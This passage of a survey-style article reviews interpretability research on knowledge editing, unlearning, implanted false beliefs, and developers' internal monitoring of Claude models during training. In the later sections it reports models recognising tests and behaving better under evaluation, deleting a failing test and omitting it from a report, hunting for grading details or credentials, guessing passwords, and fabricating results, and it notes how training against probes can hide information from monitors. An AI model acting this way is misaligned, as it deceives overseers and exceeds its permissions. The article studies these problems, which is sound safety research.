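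Probes kept out of training as a check may not be independent of the probe used in training. When Fel and colleagues sent gradients through a probe at layer 19, fixed probes that had played no part in training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Refitting the probes is more reliable, but it requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to collect for toxic comments or for opening a forbidden file, but much harder for deception that leaves no trace in the text. Developers would have the strongest reason to train on an internal signal when trying to reduce that kind of deception.

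## Do editing and unlearning change what the model represents?

Knowledge editing makes a targeted update to the weights to change one stored fact, such as the city a landmark is in. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, such as the contents of a private document. Developers usually judge both by asking the model questions, but getting the desired answer doesn't show that the stored information has changed. A small change near the output can hide information that earlier layers still compute, and an edit in one layer can override a fact that other layers still supply. A common test for hidden knowledge is to train the model on a little more text and see whether the knowledge returns.

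### How an edit works

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a matrix W in one feed-forward layer as a lookup table. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the activation at the last token of "Space Needle" serves as a key, k. The matrix turns it into a value, Wk, which helps later layers produce "Seattle". To change the answer, the researcher uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new city. The matrix then changes by the following amount, in a form adapted from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*:

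ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v* − Wk, so the edited matrix returns exactly v* for this key. Including C minimizes the average change in the outputs for other keys.

MEMIT, a follow-up by the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the wanted and current values. Up to a choice of constants, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give the update as

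ΔW = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₀ contains keys for knowledge the model should keep and λ sets how strongly to protect it.

Both formulas change other facts at least slightly. Suppose C is the identity matrix and another fact's key has the same length as k and a cosine of 0.1 with it. A ROME edit then moves the other fact's value by a tenth of the size of the edit. One such movement may not matter, but a thousand in random directions would add up to about three times the size of one edit.

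### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Meng's team used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in one part of the network. If the right answer became likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly, and used the editing method ROME to change them at nine layers. Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised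 this to only 94.8%.

The case is a little weaker than those percentages suggest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer but the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

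Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override information from another. If so, a successful edit may leave the original fact stored elsewhere in the model. They compared models only before and after editing and caution that their findings may not apply to larger models or to knowledge more complex than short factual statements.

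Later work disputes how far the conclusion extends. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods based on tracing the output tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format. Fine-tuning the components that look up the fact produced changes that held up better when the question format changed or the model was retrained. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports better edits from locating individual neurons than from causal tracing. Both results are compatible with Hase's, since they favour other ways of locating facts.

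The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this with a testbed that fixes where a model will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on it.

### What happens as edits accumulate

Models usually still work after a single edit, but they often break down after hundreds or thousands in a row. Researchers have tracked this breakdown more closely than most other processes in editing and unlearning.

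In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with each of four methods. The norm of the edited matrices, which measures the overall size of their entries, kept rising while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The team also ran Wikipedia text through GPT2-XL after 100, 500 and 2,000 ROME edits. Activation length was unchanged before layer 17, the edited layer, but fell in later layers. After 2,000 edits, activations at layer 40 were about half their original length.

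The team also trained classifiers on the unedited model to tell which of two layers an activation came from. These were almost perfect at first, but as edits accumulated, they began to fail on activations from just after the edited layer. Without refitting the classifiers, the team couldn't tell whether the model had also lost information.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge. A transformer adds together the outputs of its layers, so a layer with a large output can dominate the sum. Before editing, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total length of these outputs. After the MEMIT edits, its share was almost 40%, and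 the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. The team tracked the norms throughout, but compared the layers' contributions only before and after editing.

To test whether this growth was harmful, they added a penalty on the squared size of W − W₀, the total change to the matrix. After 10,000 edits with ordinary MEMIT, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 49.7% of the edited facts, which is about chance. With the penalty, this rose to 85.7%, and performance on unrelated tasks lasted longer. This is good evidence that large changes to the matrix cause damage, although the penalty limits every kind of change, not only growth in the norm.

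Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain why the growth can speed up. When C is the identity matrix, each ROME edit changes the squared norm as follows:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁k‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In experiments, larger matrices also led gradient descent to find longer new values, so each edit tended to make the next one larger, and the matrix's norm grew roughly exponentially. On 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits, activations had shifted after 100 MEMIT edits and much further after 500. Rescaling each new value to the length typical of the unedited model largely prevented this drift and raised average edit success over long sequences from 51.9% to 89.3%.

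Liu, Liu and colleagues derive slower worst-case growth, which is linear for methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmic for methods that account for them. The two analyses differ because theirs assumes a fixed limit on the gap between old and new values. That gap keeps growing in the feedback loop that Liu and Zhu's team measured.

The same paper's comparison of sequential and batch editing matters more than its worst-case analysis. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, but inserting 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked. The matrix can evidently store that many facts, so the losses come from how sequential methods update it. The team derived a sequential update that produces the same weights as a single batch, apart from rounding errors. *BetaEdit* (2026), which plots weight change and edit success over 2,000 steps, also finds that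 taking earlier edits into account helps preserve them.

All these measurements describe whole matrices or average activations, so they don't show how the model's representation of a particular edited fact decays. Measuring that decay would take little compute with ROME. Nothing before the edited matrix changes, so fact i keeps the same key kᵢ, and a researcher could calculate ‖Wₙkᵢ − vᵢ*‖ after every later edit to see how far the fact's value had moved from the one its edit installed.

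### Does a model represent an implanted fact as true?

A developer can also implant a fact by fine-tuning a model on documents that treat it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and persuasive system prompts. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

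They then trained a probe on the altered model's activations to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the implanted claims. If a model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, the probe should label that statement true and the correct temperature, 350°F, false. The probe usually did this after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, except for the most absurd claims.

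Models also usually passed this probe when the false claim was only in the prompt. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned models mostly defended it. So passing the probe is weak evidence of a lasting change in what the model believes, and may show only that the model treats the claim as true in the current context. AlphaEdit did poorly in the behavioural tests, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

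Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the claims had been implanted by fine-tuning on documents, it missed all the false ones about events too recent for the model's original training data, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

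A probe may detect an implanted false claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on this. Including true implanted claims controls for some effects of the training format, but not for differences in how the documents presented true and false claims. Behaviour could also be inconsistent. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

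The researchers took these measurements after training, so they don't show whether the model began repeating a claim before it represented the claim as true. Running both probes at checkpoints during fine-tuning would show whether it did.

### When is unlearning reversible?

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief retraining. One unlearning method they tested was gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the chosen text. After a single request to forget a set of paper abstracts and code, the internal changes were small. CKA similarity stayed near 1, though CKA can miss the loss of a concept. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

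They then made 100 requests in succession. To summarise the internal change, they took the two main axes of variation in the original model's activations at each layer, measured how far the activations had moved along them, and averaged the distance over layers. The table shows results for Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the text it was meant to forget:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Distance after retraining |
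|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

Before any retraining, the distance measure identifies which of the three models would fail to recover the text. Accuracy alone does not, because all three appeared to have forgotten the text after unlearning. However, a developer would not want this kind of forgetting, because unlearning had wrecked the model. Its accuracy on text it was meant to keep also fell to zero and stayed below 2% after retraining.

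Updating only selected weights while also training on text the model should keep came closer to targeted, lasting forgetting. Accuracy on the unwanted text fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on other text fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The forgetting may still not be permanent, because this retraining used none of the forgotten text, and in the main experiments as little as 10% of that text restored performance.

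The distance after this unlearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the second row of the table, where the model recovered completely. The retraining data differed, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but no single distance threshold can separate reversible from irreversible forgetting across methods. Xu, Yue and colleagues accept that the threshold depends on the method and the task.

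Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for the forgotten content itself. They first proved that a model's last layer can hold information that doesn't affect its output. The model turns a score for each possible token into a probability, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Information therefore has no effect on the output if it is encoded along a direction where moving the activation only shifts every score by the same amount.

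To test whether unlearned models still hold the forgotten information, researchers trained a separate output layer on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model. They used 80% of the questions about the forgotten material for training and the rest for testing. One question asked when Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party. The unlearned model answered 2004, but the new output layer, reading activations three layers before the end, gave the correct year, 2005. Similar leaks appeared across three benchmarks and most of the methods tested, including RMU, which scrambles activations on unwanted text and had appeared successful in earlier work using linear probes.

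A trained output layer might also learn some of the material from the questions used to train it, especially when several are about the same person or article. Running the same procedure on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the layer learns this way.

The team also built a training method, PARS, that penalises the model for whatever these output layers can recover. Training against a probe can hide information from that probe without removing it, so retraining is a useful independent check. On a set of news articles, the score for reproducing the text after retraining was 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist retraining. On questions about fictional authors, PARS and NPO, a standard unlearning method, both scored 20.4 after retraining.

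### Following unlearning step by step

Both of these unlearning studies measured finished models. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) comes closer to studying the process by examining paths through weight space between models. It reports that unlearning progresses unevenly along the path from the original model to the unlearned one, and that most methods produce models that differ internally from a model retrained without the data. But a path between two models isn't necessarily the route training took, and the study examines weights instead of representations.

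A better experiment could use the public models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without text related to biological threats. Researchers would make several copies of the unfiltered model and use a different method to unlearn that material in each. A control copy would receive the same treatment on unrelated text. Every ten steps, they would record the model's answers, the accuracy of fixed and refitted probes at several layers, and how much knowledge returned after a short, standard retraining run. The filtered model would provide a baseline for each measurement in a model that never had the knowledge.

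If the model's answers got worse while refitted probes stayed accurate, the method would be suppressing the knowledge. If the probes' accuracy later fell to the filtered model's level and retraining no longer restored the knowledge, the checkpoints would show when suppression became removal. The control copy would show whether removal happened before the model lost unrelated knowledge.

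## What have AI developers found inside their own models during training?

Most of the experiments described so far used open models, often in training runs designed to cause a problem. A company training its own frontier model can look for problems that nobody planned. It has the training data, the model's transcripts from reinforcement learning, and every checkpoint, which developers usually call a snapshot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of what it found this way in its system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models.

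### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed during post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit of the model's internals before release, which the company believed was the first for a frontier model. The team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The SAE reconstructed activations from different snapshots about equally well, which makes it less likely that the differences it showed came from a poorer fit to some snapshots.

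For each of several sets of text, the team averaged how strongly each feature fired per token and ranked the features by how much that average had risen. Four of the sets tested for misalignment. In one scenario, an AI agent could delete evidence of its own misconduct while the system wasn't logging deletions. The table shows where four features ranked, with 1 for the largest rise and a dash for any rank outside the top ten.

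| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. On the honeypots, the team measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise there. But the lists also included features for colons in data files and for C# syntax, and the feature that rose most on the financial crimes test was one for sexual roleplay.

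The features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but most of that change was in features for the formatting of a conversation. On a sycophancy test, features for factual explanation rose, which fits the model having become less sycophantic.

On the honeypots, the features that became less active included one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had really become better aligned. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell the most.

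The comparison covers everything that happened between two snapshots, and there was no forked run, so it can't show which data or training method caused the changes. One obvious candidate is Anthropic's use of training scenarios that closely resembled the synthetic honeypots, since a model that has seen many such scenarios may well learn what they have in common.

Anthropic also compared the models' outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the method exaggerates the difference between two models' scores:

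amplified score = new + α (new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = −1 gives the old one. At α = 1, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified model said more often, and often earlier, that it was being tested. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which suggests that training against sycophancy could go too far.

### Does recognising a test improve the score?

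A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. To check for this, the team chose 14 directions that might represent being in a test. Ten were SAE features, including the four in the table. The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The team then suppressed the directions one at a time by steering against each at every token.

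| Test | Model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, each of the 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about being tested, but only some produced misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1 to 5%. Suppressing ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the increase in misaligned actions. The control is less exact for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the team didn't standardise their lengths.

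In a separate set of automated audits, a second AI model invented scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature again made the audited model behave worse. In one audit, it trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Mostly, it went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

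These results make it harder to use test scores to measure progress during training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of scenarios it recognises as tests from 20% to 80%, measured misbehaviour falls by three-quarters, from 8% to 2%, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real.

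Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. The research sabotage result supports this, since Sonnet 4.5's rate of a few percent is far below Sonnet 4's 40%. The honeypot result is much weaker support, because Sonnet 4.5's 8 or 9 misaligned actions in 100 are hardly different from Sonnet 4's 11. These comparisons also favoured Sonnet 4, because its recognition of tests was not suppressed. Anthropic expects test recognition to affect other Claude models too, so a fairer comparison would steer both models.

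The team repeated the steering on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved without steering. Suppression increased misaligned actions more in this snapshot than in the final model, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training also improved behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. That's plausible, but suppression also worked more completely on the earlier snapshot, reducing remarks about tests to zero for almost every direction. The final model may have behaved better under steering partly because it could still recognise the test.

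To see how much the features matter without steering, the team collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned. Most of the variation between responses must have had other causes.

### Monitoring reinforcement learning in Claude Mythos Preview

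Comparing two snapshots says little about what happened between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a system that checked the model's activations at intervals during post-training, focusing on reinforcement learning:

1. Choose concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested and distress. Use sets of contrasting prompts to find SAE features for them, and add notable features from earlier investigations.
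2. Periodically sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation that each feature reaches in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discard clusters in which the feature fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction.
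5. Filter the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and have people review the worst.

The last two steps matter because a threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. Fifty features that fire independently would together flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts.

In one transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and found it. A feature for strategic manipulation fired during the search. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired while the model was considering it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions, even though this solution was harmless. A check of the finished work would probably have missed this risk.

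Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal. This removes the most direct pressure on the model to evade the monitor, though fixing flagged problems still adds some. Anthropic published examples but no rates for false alarms or missed problems, so the evidence shows that the system can find real problems but not how reliably it does.

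The team also used an "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of the model that they had trained to describe single activations in words. In one training episode, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. The model never wrote about being graded, but at about 10% of tokens the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

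The prompt mentioned a reward, so the model had reason to expect grading. No SAE feature for grading fired, which the team attributes to the limits of its dictionary. The verbalizer can invent details, though the team considers a theme solid evidence if it recurs across many tokens. The team didn't test whether these unspoken thoughts affected what the model did.

Mythos Preview also behaved worse when the team suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. In an early version of the model, this mainly made it cooperate more with people trying to misuse it, and deception and power-seeking changed little.

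### A failed search for internal causes

Anthropic reports a largely negative result from trying to explain why training made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. The team cut off transcripts just before the model misbehaved, then had both the pretrained model and the final model continue from that point. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The pretrained model is an imperfect baseline because it was continuing text written by a post-trained model, which may already have contained hints of misbehaviour.

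The team then tried to trace these changes to particular features but mostly couldn't. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training. They also found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activation had shifted.

A simple model shows why this is a problem. Suppose a feature fires with strength a, and each unit of activation changes the behaviour by e, so that its contribution is ae. Between an early snapshot (0) and a late one (1), the contribution changes by

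a₁e₁ − a₀e₀ = e₀(a₁ − a₀) + a₁(e₁ − e₀)

Comparing activations measures only a₁ − a₀. If the activation a doubles from 1 to 2 while e falls from 3 to 1, the feature's contribution falls from 3 to 2. Researchers who steered only one of the snapshots would wrongly conclude that it had risen.

A feature may have more than one effect, even within one snapshot. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and that the action is bad, so a rise in its activation during training could accompany either better or worse behaviour.

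This also matters for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where Anthropic argued that increased activity in the "fake or suspicious content" feature had probably contributed to the improved scores, because suppressing the feature caused misbehaviour. This argument holds only if the feature did much the same thing in both snapshots. The steering results suggest that test-related directions reduced misbehaviour in both, but by different amounts.

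When given the same text, persona vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism were more active in the final Mythos Preview than in the pretrained model. In experiments on an earlier version, steering with these vectors made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Post-training may therefore have made the model more careful, although Anthropic says the effects of post-training were generally complex.

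The team had more success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour. In some cases they found data that had reinforced something very similar. Anthropic suggests that such data may explain at least some of the changes better than any general internal mechanism. A text match doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour without a forked run, and the method only works when the behaviour involves distinctive text. It would have helped little with the sycophancy that Fel and colleagues studied in OLMo 3, where no small set of examples seemed to be responsible.

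### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of graders had increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a different trend for this next version. A Claude model read transcripts from throughout reinforcement learning and marked those in which the model being trained wrote about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Most of the long coding episodes were already marked at the start, and the rates stayed roughly level. The team reported short and long episodes separately because their rates differed a lot and the lengths shifted during training. A combined average could have risen or fallen just because the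 mix of episodes had changed, and averages of internal features can mislead in the same way.

That measure covers only what the model wrote. Anthropic also analysed Mythos 5.1's internal activations, but only from one early snapshot, so the analysis doesn't show any change over time. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. A Claude model used this tool to look for differences between what Mythos 5.1 wrote and what it represented internally, mainly in transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 reported that its new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run the game. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words included "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic found the same kinds of problem as in earlier models and no sign of significant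 misalignment.

The Mythos 5.1 team found one of the more serious training problems by reading transcripts. In some tasks, the model had to operate a computer through its screen, starting from a login page, but wasn't given a password. Training therefore rewarded guessing common passwords and, in extreme cases, creating new access keys. In a follow-up test on tasks without this flaw, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details every time, and in about 20% of attempts it tried something more drastic.

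Earlier Claude models guessed login details in that test too, so the flawed tasks in this run may not have caused the guessing. Anthropic then audited all of its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future runs until it could improve them.

Reading transcripts may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. It now focuses more on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, in training and in use, and on finding the causes of particular incidents. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already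 built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's closest published counterpart is Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' work on the toxic persona feature. But they caused the misalignment deliberately, whereas Anthropic was looking for unplanned changes in models it planned to deploy. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that finding compares the two models' text and doesn't describe how either changed internally during training.

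Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift a year before Lindsey's update. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems and measuring the results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

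### Outsiders cannot repeat these studies

Nobody outside Anthropic can replicate these results, because that would require the model's weights at several points in training, the sparse autoencoders, the test prompts and the training data, none of which is public. Outside researchers can test a released Claude model's behaviour, but they can't read its activations or compare it with an earlier snapshot.

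Anthropic also chooses which features, transcripts and snapshots to describe, and other Claude models do much of the labelling and grading. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted some omissions, including two incidents that staff had grouped with one described in the card. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe these incidents and considered them less concerning. Publishing this exchange is more open than most companies would be, but it does not replace an outside check.

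Researchers can still test the methods on open models. They could apply one dictionary to two snapshots of OLMo and steer both to measure how often a feature's effect changes during ordinary post-training. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also use forked runs to check whether the examples found by a text search caused the behaviour.
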